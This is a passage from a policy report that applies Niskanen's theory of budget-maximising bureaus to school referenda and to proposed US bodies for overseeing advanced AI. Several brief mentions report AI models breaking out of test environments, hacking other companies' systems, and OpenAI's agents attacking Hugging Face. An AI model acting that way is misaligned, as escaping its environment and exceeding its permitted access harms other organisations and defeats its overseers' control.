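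The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied school spending in New York State, where the state matched local spending only up to a limit, so districts that spent more faced a higher price for the next dollar. They estimated that spending barely responded to price when they used the usual method, which ignores this, and responded much more when they used a method that accounts for it. McGuire's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that local agencies have as much power as Niskanen assumed, but his test could easily have missed more modest power.

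### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came unusually close to making all-or-nothing offers. A district could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. To spend more, it had to propose a budget that its voters could only accept or reject. If they rejected it and the district gave up, the schools had to manage on the legal limit, their fallback budget. In some districts this was too little to keep the schools open, and a few closed for months.

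Suppose the median voter, who has as many voters wanting more than she does as wanting less, would like to spend $1,000 per student. Suppose also that she dislikes spending $100 too much exactly as much as spending $100 too little. If the fallback is $900, she will accept any proposal up to $1,100, because that is no further from her ideal than the fallback is. If the fallback is $600, she will accept up to $1,400. In general, the most that a school board can get past her is

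2M − R

where M is the amount she wants and R is the fallback. A board that wanted only what its voters wanted would propose $1,000 in both cases. A board that wanted the largest budget would ask for more where the fallback was worse.

Romer and Rosenthal worked out this theory in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) and noticed that most voters may be better off if the board can levy some tax without their permission. If voters must approve every dollar, the board can threaten to leave them with no schools at all. The same logic applies to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve, even though the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how big a new one is worth building.

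Oregon was a good place to test the theory because its fallbacks were largely a historical accident. A district's legal limit was roughly what it had spent in 1916, increased by 6 percent a year. By 1971 each dollar of that base had grown to about $25. A district that had spent little or nothing in 1916 therefore had a very low fallback, however many children it now had to teach, and school officials could not change it.

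In a summary of the Oregon research, Romer and colleagues report that districts whose fallback budgets were too low to keep their schools open spent about 15 percent more per student than districts whose fallback budgets were just high enough. Districts that held no referendum spent more than 99 percent of what the law allowed. Some of their voters would presumably have been content with less, so boards that followed their voters should have stopped short of the limit more often.

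Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, obtained a similar figure from 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. They estimated that the threat of closure began when the fallback was below about $211 per student, and that districts with fallbacks just below that level proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than districts just above it. Both figures come from the same state's schools and overlapping research teams, so they are not independent confirmations.

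Ladha and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of school spending in these districts at about 0.37. At that elasticity, McGuire's test would have shown no sign of a budget maximiser in Oregon, even though the boards got more money wherever they had a stronger threat.

### How far a school board could push

Oregon's voters did limit how much a school board could get. Proposing $50 per student too much, about 5 percent of the average budget, would have cut the expected yes vote from 53.5 to 44.6 percent. Voters rejected the first budget proposal in 42 of the 111 districts.

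After losing a vote, most boards cut their request little or not at all. Sixteen of the 42 resubmitted the same proposal, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 percent. All 42 eventually won approval for a budget, 25 of them on the second attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that the first defeat brings out the voters who have most to lose from a closure. They cite a Michigan school district where voters rejected a budget, then approved an identical one when more women with school-age children turned out.

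Voters were also badly informed about where the money came from. Oregon gave its districts an average of $229 per student in state aid, when the average first proposal was $957. If voters had taken this aid into account, they would have wanted to raise less from local taxes. Ladha and colleagues found that they behaved almost as if it did not exist. A dollar of aid therefore raised spending by about a dollar, and the aid raised proposed budgets by roughly 30 percent. Ignorance of the aid also made the fallback look worse than it was, which in many districts could have added the 14.3 percent on top. Voters' ignorance of how much the state was paying had much the same effect as sponsors' ignorance of what a service costs in Niskanen's model.

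The 30 percent figure may not hold for other periods. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referenda between 1981 and 1986, reports that large districts used state aid to replace local property taxes almost dollar for dollar. Those districts still used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more than their voters wanted. The evidence that districts use the threat is therefore more consistent than the evidence that voters are unaware of the aid.

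These studies all test for excess spending, which is close to Niskanen's original prediction but not the same. None of them measured what the extra 15 percent bought. It could have paid for smaller classes, which would be more output than the median voter wanted, or for administrators with little to do, which would be waste.

### What happened when voters could refuse more safely

Oregon later changed the fallback, which provided an even better test. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed every district at least as many dollars as it had spent the year before if its voters rejected the proposed budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared this period with the years before it and concluded that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School officials presumably wanted money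 as much as ever, but voters now had less to lose by rejecting their budgets.

New York's districts had always been in a similar position. A district whose voters rejected its budget could adopt a "contingency" budget that kept the schools running, though it might have to cancel activities such as sports. Across 544 districts in 1975–76, the average yes vote on the first proposal was 63 percent. Many boards could therefore have asked for more and still won.

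The larger New York districts looked more like Niskanen's bureaus. Their yes votes averaged close to 50 percent, as expected if a board asks for as much as it can get. A district with 10,000 students also spent about 9.6 percent more per student than a similar one with 1,000. But people in a large district probably disagree more about how much to spend, which would also make votes closer. Romer and colleagues concluded that disagreement was the main reason for the difference in votes, and that more ambitious boards played some role.

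The importance of the fallback is a problem for advocates of zero-based budgeting. Miller and Moe opposed it because it makes politicians reveal what they would pay. Romer and Rosenthal objected that a programme that has to justify itself from zero also has a fallback of zero. If an overworked committee can't examine the request properly, and most of its members would hate to lose the programme, the agency can overcharge more easily than if the committee could repeat last year's budget. But a fallback of last year's budget can also keep a programme nobody needs going for years.

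### Comparing public and private suppliers

The comparisons of public and private suppliers that Niskanen asked for usually look at unit costs, so they test for waste.

The early results favoured Niskanen. In *Comparing the Efficiency of Private and Public Production*, Borcherding, Pommerehne and Schneider (1982) reviewed about fifty studies from five countries and found that the private supplier was cheaper in most of them. They blamed a lack of competition more than public ownership itself. Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010) later combined the statistical studies of water supply and rubbish collection in *Is Private Production of Public Services Cheaper than Public Production?* and found no systematic saving from private production. The results depended on the period, the service and the policy environment.

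In the worked example, a slack-seeking bureau spent $158 per unit, against $100 in a competitive industry. A gap that large should show up even in rough data, so the later findings are evidence against widespread slack in these two services. They are weaker evidence about services like defence, where the sponsor can't compare what it pays with what a neighbouring town pays. Studies of what governments pay would also miss an agency's inefficiency if a private contractor produced more cheaply but kept the difference as profit.

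Niskanen's prediction that bureaus use too much capital also lacks clear support. Conybeare calls the estimates inconclusive, and one study he cites, by William Orzechowski, found that public universities in Virginia used less capital-intensive methods than private ones.

The original model predicts that output will fall when private firms take over from a bureau, but Conybeare explains why the fall could be small even if the model is right. Some skills and equipment, such as postal sorting machines or fighter jets, have few other uses. The new owner can't easily sell what it no longer needs, so it saves less by cutting production. Output that stays high after privatisation therefore doesn't show that the bureau had been the right size.

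### The last week of the fiscal year

If an agency has more money than its work requires, some of it should be left over as the year ends. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, used federal purchasing records to study what American agencies buy just before their unspent money expires. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year and made up nearly 9 percent of the year's purchases.

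Timing alone is weak evidence of waste, since a delivery in September may be as useful as one in May. But information technology projects that agencies bought at the end of the fiscal year had substantially lower quality ratings than those bought earlier. This is stronger evidence of waste than the 2005 Pentagon audit, which covered only purchases that auditors had selected.

However, the surge doesn't show that budgets were too large. Suppose an agency that fights forest fires needs $90 million in a mild year and $100 million in a bad one. Congress sensibly gives it $100 million, and its managers sensibly hold back $10 million until the danger has passed. In a mild year, they then have a few weeks to spend that $10 million or lose it, and they might spend it on a computer system worth only $6 million. That would waste $4 million even though nobody wanted a larger budget or lied about costs.

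Liebman and Mahoney also analysed what the government would gain by letting agencies carry unused money into the next year. The Justice Department could already do this to some extent for information technology, and they found no comparable fall in the quality of its year-end projects. In the example, the fire managers would keep the $10 million until they found something worth buying.

Letting an agency carry money over reduces year-end spending only if the sponsor lets the agency benefit from what it saves. If Congress sees $10 million in the account and cuts the next appropriation by $10 million, the managers will go back to buying computers in September. If Congress never checks the account, an agency head who wants slack can build up a reserve for her own projects.

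### How Chile's budget office protects itself

Budget offices have to act before economists agree on how much agencies overproduce or overspend. Cornejo Rallo (2021), in *Controlando al "burócrata maximizador del presupuesto"* ("Controlling the budget-maximising bureaucrat"), examines the rules that Chile's Budget Directorate imposes on agencies. He argues that the rules make sense only if their designers expect officials to behave much as Niskanen said.

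Most of the rules are in notes to the annual budget, which have the force of law. The notes limit how many people an agency may employ and the total it may spend on them. They also cap overtime, the number of vehicles, and the number and cost of outside consultants. A 2019 presidential instruction limited the pay of a consultant with a postgraduate degree and at least ten years' experience to 90 percent of an undersecretary's monthly pay. Only the top two ranks of an agency were entitled to a mobile phone.

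An agency can raise its payroll without breaking either of the two limits on staff. Suppose it has 100 posts at $30,000 each, and ten of them are vacant for half the year, which frees $150,000. The agency's head, who can set the pay grade of staff on annual contracts, uses the money to give 50 people a raise of $3,000. The next year the vacancies are filled, the raises continue, and the same 100 posts cost 5 percent more. Cornejo Rallo notes that the head may have good reasons, such as stopping the best staff from leaving for better-paid agencies. In 2020 Chile began to require agencies to submit planned raises and extra hiring for approval, then froze both when the pandemic arrived.

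Cornejo Rallo treats these controls as a sign that Niskanen's theory is still valid. But they show what the Budget Directorate fears, not what officials would do without them. Many of the rules also target spare money rather than the size of the budget, so limits on cars, phones and newspaper subscriptions fit the revised theory better than the original.

An agency can obey every limit on staff and vehicles and still run a programme that costs more than it is worth. The limits can also create waste. An agency might be able to inspect more factories with one more car and one fewer inspector, but a limit on cars prevents the swap. A researcher who compared the agency's costs with a private firm's might then blame self-interested officials for a difference that the budget office caused.

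### When excess appears and how large it is

The clearest excess spending occurs when one body controls the proposal and rejecting it would hurt the people who decide. In Oregon, the best-documented case of an agency using an all-or-nothing offer, the excess was about 15 percent of spending per student. This is well below Niskanen's original prediction. In his main example, the bureau's budget is 94 percent above the efficient level.

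The 15 percent may understate the total excess, because it compares districts under threat of closure with districts just beyond the threat, whose boards probably had some bargaining power too. But what the median voter regards as excess may be worth having for other people. When children leave a district, their education benefits their new neighbours, and the voters who paid for it have no reason to count that benefit. Conybeare makes this point about public services whose benefits spread beyond the area that pays. A sponsor in that position asks for too little, so when an agency gets more than the sponsor wants, the result may be closer to the right amount.

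There is no similar figure for waste. The year-end surge shows that American agencies buy some things they would not have bought with more time, but it covers only purchases and can't reveal steady waste from October to August. The comparisons with private firms suggest that waste is small in some services where the buyer can see prices and count the output. Nobody has a comparable measure for services like diplomacy or defence, where Niskanen expected the problem to be worst.

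The Oregon safety net is probably a better guide to established agencies than the threat of closure. When Congress fails to agree on new appropriations, it usually extends funding at close to the previous year's level, so refusing an increase seldom means losing the service. A new programme has no previous budget to extend. If legislators badly want it and only one agency can supply it, they face a choice much closer to the one Niskanen described.

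## What each account predicts for bodies that oversee advanced AI

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Early versions would have created a Frontier Model Division to collect the developers' safety certificates. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball imagined what an official in the division would do all day.

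In Ball's scenario, the official has little work. If criminals used AI to attack water plants, the FBI and the state's Attorney General would step in, and if nobody did, the developers' certificates would simply be filed. Then parents start to replace public schools with AI tutors, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators. The division has no authority over schools, but it understands the models, and the legislators control its budget. So it rereads a developer's certificate, decides that the safety claims are doubtful, and demands the company's records or sues. Grateful legislators then give it wider powers and more staff. Ball added that the division could also extend its own reach. The bill covered a new model only if it cost at least $100 million to train, but adapted versions of such models came under a separate computing threshold, which the division could change at will.

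Ball's story remains a thought experiment because the division was never created. Legislators replaced it in the bill with a small board in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. SB 53, which California passed a year later, sends companies' incident reports to the state's existing emergency office and leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

### Which part of Niskanen the critics use

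Budget maximisation plays a small part in Ball's story. The idle staff resemble Parkinson's officials more than Niskanen's, and they would behave the same way if they only wanted to keep their jobs. Teachers' unions put pressure on the division through legislators, who use its budget to get what they want. Here the sponsor controls the bureau, as Weingast and Moran thought Congress controlled the Federal Trade Commission.

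A reader commented under the essay that having no agency might be worse. If a scandal breaks when there is no agency, politicians will write a new law in a panic, and the same interest groups will be there to influence it.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that general laws on fraud, negligence and contract can handle most new technology, and that legislators should be slow to give officials new enforcement powers over AI. He cites Niskanen to support the point that officials pursue their own interests, which he lists as "reduced workloads, career advancement, prestige, and job security". The list leaves out a larger budget, and an official who wants less work has some reason to avoid expanding the agency.

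Dickinson's detailed predictions don't depend on budgets either.

| Prediction | Who makes it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator with little to do will look for something to police | Hyperdimensional | Officials who want to prove their worth |
| Established professions will turn the regulator against AI products that compete with them | Hyperdimensional | Interest-group pressure |
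| Legislators will reward a helpful regulator with powers and staff | Hyperdimensional | Sponsors' power, and some wish for growth |
| Officials will demand more than the law requires | Dickinson | Fear of blame |
| Officials will choose cases that make headlines | Dickinson | Ambition |
| Officials will go easy on firms they hope to join | Dickinson | Careers outside government |

The last three have conflicting effects, as Dickinson accepts when he writes that agency staff will sometimes be too cautious and sometimes too aggressive. His argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a regulator will be neutral, but it doesn't predict whether an AI regulator would be too strict or too lenient. He also cites both Weingast and Moran's study and Niskanen's book. The two are hard to combine, because officials' own wishes matter less when a committee controls their agency more closely.

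His best evidence for Ball's fear of a widening remit is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 against people who broke into sensitive computers, mainly the government's. A 1996 amendment extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and let private parties sue. Employers then used it against disloyal staff, and prosecutors could threaten people over ordinary breaches of a computer-use policy, until the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021. Congress, private litigants and the spread of computers greatly widened the law's reach without any bureau trying to enlarge its budget.

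Dickinson's example of blame avoidance is the Food and Drug Administration, which suffers more for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. The comparison applies only to an AI oversight body that can stop a release, which Ball's imagined division could not do. Even a body with that power may be blamed more for delay than the FDA is, because an AI developer, unlike most patients waiting for a drug, knows exactly which product the regulator is holding up and can tell its customers, the press and Congress. In the earlier drug example, the regulator approved the drug once it bore more than a third of the blame for delay. An AI regulator that faced well-funded complaints about every late decision could easily pass that point.

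### An overseer may be too small

A year later, Ball (2025) warned of a different funding problem in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thought Congress might underfund even a well-designed overseer with bipartisan support. His example was the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces limits on AI chip exports. Both parties frequently backed those limits, but the bureau had outdated computer systems and faced a possible budget cut of about a tenth.

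The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would since give that bureau $414.2 million, compared with about $191 million in fiscal 2024. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026, and negotiators have yet to settle the final amounts. If the increase passes, Ball's example will show that Congress can leave an agency short of money for years and then double its budget when congressional priorities change. Neither the shortage nor an increase that depends on Congress's priorities fits an agency that can extract whatever budget it wants.

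Ball's two predictions are compatible, because a regulator's remit can widen while its budget stays small, since firms bear many of the costs. That combination may be worse than a large regulator. Suppose a licensing body has ten reviewers who can each assess four models a year, and developers submit 60. The queue grows by 20 models a year, and after two years it contains a full year's work. The reviewers can then make developers wait, or read the developers' own test results and approve what looks fine. A body with twenty more reviewers would look bloated judged by staff numbers alone, but it might serve both the public and the developers better.

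Conybeare's point about services that benefit people outside the jurisdiction that funds them also applies to AI testing. If testing in Washington prevents an accident, people in other countries benefit, so a Congress that counted only the benefits to its own voters would choose too small a budget.

### Influence by the companies

The firms that an AI oversight body regulates could capture it, steering it away from the public's interests and towards their own. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that put too much weight on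 some goals at the expense of others.

Seventeen interviews can show what informed people suspect and how the influence might work, but not how often companies got their way. Dickinson gives a fuller account of one case, California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had paid for a ballot measure on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own law to head it off, using some language from industry lobbyists. When the state later set up a privacy agency, its officials depended on the regulated companies to explain what the rules would do. Dickinson concedes that the law still gave users new rights, so the companies' influence weakened the law but didn't defeat it.

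Ball (2025) doubts that AI companies are the main danger. He observes that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and he is more worried about teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose income AI threatens. They might, for example, press for a rule requiring a licensed professional to check the output of any AI system that does similar work. The regulator will probably be too lenient if the companies have more influence and too strict if the professions do, and either could happen at any budget.

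In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House, and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. He attributed this to the company's business interests. The draft is good evidence that the company tried to influence the law, but weaker evidence of its motive, since a company that wanted regulation might also propose what it thought could pass.

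By early December, members of Congress had put forward three much stronger proposals, so the company's draft has not determined which options Congress considers. But none of the three is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Wei's experts feared an absence of rules, among other outcomes, but Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects, so delay alone is poor evidence of capture.

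### Do Niskanen's assumptions hold?

The best place to check Niskanen's assumptions is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's main office for testing advanced AI. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Niskanen assumes that the head of a bureau gains from a larger budget while in office. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Fall left too soon to see a budget request through. Raman has a much larger institute to run, and more money for CAISI may mean less for his other laboratories. A permanent regulator with a long-serving head would fit the assumption better.

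CAISI is one of several suppliers of AI testing. Developers test their own models, private evaluators test them too, and Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Congress could compare CAISI's tests with any of these. But if a law says that only one office may approve a release, no private evaluator can give that approval instead.

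**Does a testing body know its costs better than Congress does?** Most of what it buys has a market price. If 40 experts cost $300,000 each and computing costs $8 million, a committee's staff could check the $20 million total in an afternoon. They would have more trouble checking whether the job needs 40 experts or 200. At a committee meeting in June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote a bill to put CAISI into law, said it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

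In Niskanen's model, the sponsor knows what the bureau's output is worth to it. With AI testing, neither Congress nor CAISI knows how much is enough, though CAISI's staff can probably make a better guess. An office that privately thought $30 million was plenty could ask for $60 million, and few legislators would feel able to argue. This opportunity to exaggerate will shrink as Congress sees what several years of testing cost.

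CAISI is in a poor position to make Congress an all-or-nothing offer. Its request has to go through NIST, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office first, and if Congress refused, CAISI would normally keep about its old budget. Suppose CAISI had $10 million last year and the legislator with the deciding vote wants it to have $20 million. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning about Oregon's schools, she would accept at most $30 million, which is as far above her ideal as $10 million is below it. If refusing would close the office, she would accept up to $40 million.

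A licensing body would have a stronger threat. If the law forbids developers to release a model without approval and the body runs short of reviewers, releases will slow down or stop, and legislators will hear about it from the companies, their investors and their customers. The Oregon districts whose schools would have closed had a similar threat. The strength of the threat depends on how the law treats late decisions. If a model could be released automatically after 90 days without an answer, an understaffed regulator would have a much weaker threat, but the public would also have less protection.

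Congress can count the evaluations an AI oversight body completes, but one might take an afternoon and another might occupy a team for three months. Under Thompson's scheme, in which the sponsor pays by the unit, a body that received $200,000 per evaluation would lose money on a thorough one that cost $1 million, so it would do quick ones. Congress really wants fewer accidents, but an accident that testing prevented leaves no record, so the output of AI oversight, like that of defence, is harder to measure than that of rubbish collection.

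In Niskanen's model, the hidden information is the bureau's costs. AI oversight also depends on knowing how dangerous the models are, which developers learn first. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. If companies hide incidents, Congress will undervalue oversight and pay for too little of it. An agency that wanted more money might instead exaggerate the danger.

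Hearing about AI incidents may lead legislators to value testing more highly, whether or not CAISI campaigns for it. Introducing an outline of new legislation, Representative Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

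A government that put its own testers inside the companies would reduce the companies' information advantage. But those testers would then know things that Congress didn't, including how much testing each model needed, which would bring their agency closer to Niskanen's description. On the whole, his model fits a licensing body with its own testers much better than it fits CAISI as it is now.

### What the record shows so far

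CAISI's funding in 2026 looks nothing like the result of successful budget maximisation. An authorisation sets what Congress may spend on an office, but a separate appropriation has to supply the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Fiscal year | Decision | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Appropriation by Congress | Up to $10 million | Congress passed it |
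| 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation in Obernolte's bill | $20 million a year | The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
| 2027 to 2032 | Obernolte's amendment to the same bill | $100 million a year | He withdrew it |

The public request for the fivefold increase came from a legislator, Obernolte, who called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the bill would make CAISI do. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but preferred to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill. This fits Miller and Moe's account, in which the lawmakers who care most about a service run the committee that oversees it. It doesn't rule out Niskanen's, because an agency can ask for money through a friendly legislator, and what CAISI's staff told Obernolte in private is unknown. If they were behind the amendment, they did not get the increase.

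The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, much as Chile's budget office controls its agencies. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too, saying that the right number was not yet clear. The limit would stop a budget-seeking bureaucrat from filling CAISI with staff, but it could also leave CAISI unable to test the models Congress wants tested.

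Other governments have given their AI bodies different powers and budgets. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can seek fines against their developers. Britain announced an initial £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which studies and tests models but has no power to block them. That sum was start-up funding, not a yearly budget, so it isn't directly comparable with CAISI's $10 million, but it is more than ten times as large for a body that does similar work. The two governments probably valued the work differently, since British officials are unlikely to have wanted ten times as much money as American ones.

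American sponsors have clearly been able to refuse new agencies' budget requests, but a few years is too short a time to show whether those agencies would later become too large. Downs thought the wish for a bigger budget was strongest in an agency's early years, but a new agency also has few allies and nothing to bargain with. Niskanen worried about established bureaus whose sponsors had come to depend on them.

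Budget growth would be weak evidence for Niskanen's model at this stage. AI models are becoming more capable and alarming incidents have multiplied, so a Congress in full control of its agencies would also be spending more on oversight. A rise in CAISI's budget to $100 million would fit every account in this report. Evidence against Niskanen would be easier to recognise, for example if CAISI's work doubled while its budget stayed flat. Supporting his model would require some sign that the money exceeded what the work was worth, and nobody has yet tried to estimate that.

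### Three bills for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The office could soon become much more powerful. Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with members of both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says it would have required audits and incident reports and replaced state rules with uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-led that version, has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new one. The MONITOR Act comes from Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

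All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
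| How the government controls releases | It can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Other features | The least prescriptive of the three | In effect, puts the Trump administration's current practice into law | CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

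Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

The bills would give officials very different budgets. Suppose the government places eight evaluators in each of six leading developers, at $300,000 each per year. That would cost $14.4 million a year, more than CAISI's whole appropriation for 2026, without counting computing or staff to write standards. If developers instead paid independent organisations to do the testing, the regulator might need only a small staff to check the testers' work.

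Niskanen's and Dunleavy's accounts predict different preferences among these designs. An official who wants the largest budget should prefer the SAFE AI design, because the testers and their salaries would belong to her agency. A senior official of the kind Dunleavy described should prefer FRONTIER or MONITOR, which would give her a small group of experts and interesting decisions, with no large testing staff to manage. Officials normally support the administration's position, so their public statements might not reveal these preferences. Their behaviour after a law passed would be better evidence.

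Each account makes at least one prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Niskanen's original model | If a standard evaluation becomes much cheaper and the number of models stays the same, the regulator's budget does not fall | The budget falls roughly in line with the cost |
| Niskanen's revised theory | The regulator spends more on a comparable evaluation than independent organisations do | Its costs are the same or lower |
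| Control by Congress | When new members take over the committees, the regulator changes which risks and companies it concentrates on | Its priorities stay the same, or change only when the President's do |
| Control by the President | The regulator's priorities follow the White House even when the committees disagree | They follow the committees |
| Bureau-shaping | Senior officials pass routine testing to outsiders and keep the standards and the difficult cases | They fight to keep routine testing in the agency |
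| Autonomy | The regulator tries to avoid a well-funded task that doesn't suit it | It accepts the task and asks for more like it |
| Reputation | Reviews slow down after the press reports harm from an approved model, although staff and budget are unchanged | Review times stay the same |
| Commitment to a mission | Expert staff leave when politicians take away their discretion, even at the same pay | They leave no more often than other staff |
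| Capture by AI companies | Final rules move from the first draft towards what the largest developers asked for, more than towards other comments of similar quality | The changes favour no group in particular |

The two predictions about political control may be the first that anyone can test. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, while President Trump remains in office. For the next two years the committees and the White House will probably want different things from CAISI, which already exists and doesn't need any of the bills to pass. Unlike Weingast and Moran, a researcher could plan the study before the committees change, and record which models and risks CAISI tests before and after.

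Congress may also happen to test whether officials put autonomy ahead of budget. The wider framework that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in 2026 combined rules for advanced models with provisions for monitoring AI's effects on jobs. If Congress offered CAISI money for labour statistics, a budget maximiser would take it. An official who put autonomy first, as Wilson describes, would suggest that the Labor Department was better qualified, because every unwelcome unemployment figure would bring her new critics.

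The predictions about cost are harder to test because the work keeps changing. An evaluation of a 2028 model may cost twice as much as one of a 2026 model because the newer model can do more, and a researcher who ignored that would mistake the extra cost for waste. The fairest comparison would be to give the regulator and an independent organisation the same model in the same month, then compare their costs and the number of serious faults each found. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do the testing itself, so Congress would have to commission the independent evaluation. Under the other two bills, researchers could compare several organisations with one another, but not with a government evaluation.

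## How funding and structure would change an AI overseer's incentives

A legislature that sets up an AI overseer has little control over what the overseer's officials want, but it can decide who funds their work, whether they have rivals, and what happens to money they don't spend. Drug, bank and nuclear regulators have worked under several of these arrangements for decades.

### Competing overseers

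Niskanen's favourite remedy was competition among bureaus, with the legislature moving work to the best performers. Two proposals for AI oversight also rely on competition, but they let the developer choose its overseer.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe an arrangement that would work as follows:

1. A government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as the frequency of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
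2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Each company picks one and may switch later.
4. The private regulators write requirements, check compliance and penalise breaches. They also compete to invent better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.
5. The government audits the private regulators to see whether they are achieving the outcome.

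The scheme addresses two problems: officials can't write technical rules as fast as AI changes, and the industry bodies that write technical standards have no democratic mandate to decide, for example, how much bias is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark point out that under the international standard for managing AI, businesses are to adopt objectives such as fairness but work out the technical detail themselves.

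Ball's version draws on theirs but is voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies with the right expertise and independence from the industry. A developer may ask one of these bodies for a certificate, and the body then audits the developer once a year against published safety and security standards. In return, the developer is protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits over harm) when other people misuse its models. It loses that protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if its overseer withdraws the certificate.

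Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which aren't liable when a customer commits fraud by phone. The liability protection he proposes would not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, a certificate would probably have made no difference to OpenAI's liability. Joining would therefore give developers the least protection for accidents inside their own laboratories, and such accidents have caused much of the recent alarm.

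Both proposals come from people with a stake in them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which a regulatory market would cover. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, when he published his proposal. Fathom (2026) later welcomed the original FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party checks.

Some states have already adopted parts of the idea. Illinois requires major developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California passed two laws in September 2026. One sets criteria for approving verification organisations, and the other will bar unregistered people, from 2029, from carrying out certain AI audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while a software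 trade association objected to a separate Californian regime. The California audits check whether a company has the controls that state law requires. Private regulators under either proposal would have more power because they would write their own standards.

### Would developers choose the laxest overseer?

Niskanen's remedy has bureaus compete to please the legislature, but if developers choose their overseers, the overseers compete to please developers, who want low costs and quick approval. Some developers also want a certificate that customers will respect, which gives them a reason to avoid an overseer with a poor reputation. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* makes this argument, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But Andersen approved those accounts even though it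 had a valuable reputation to lose.

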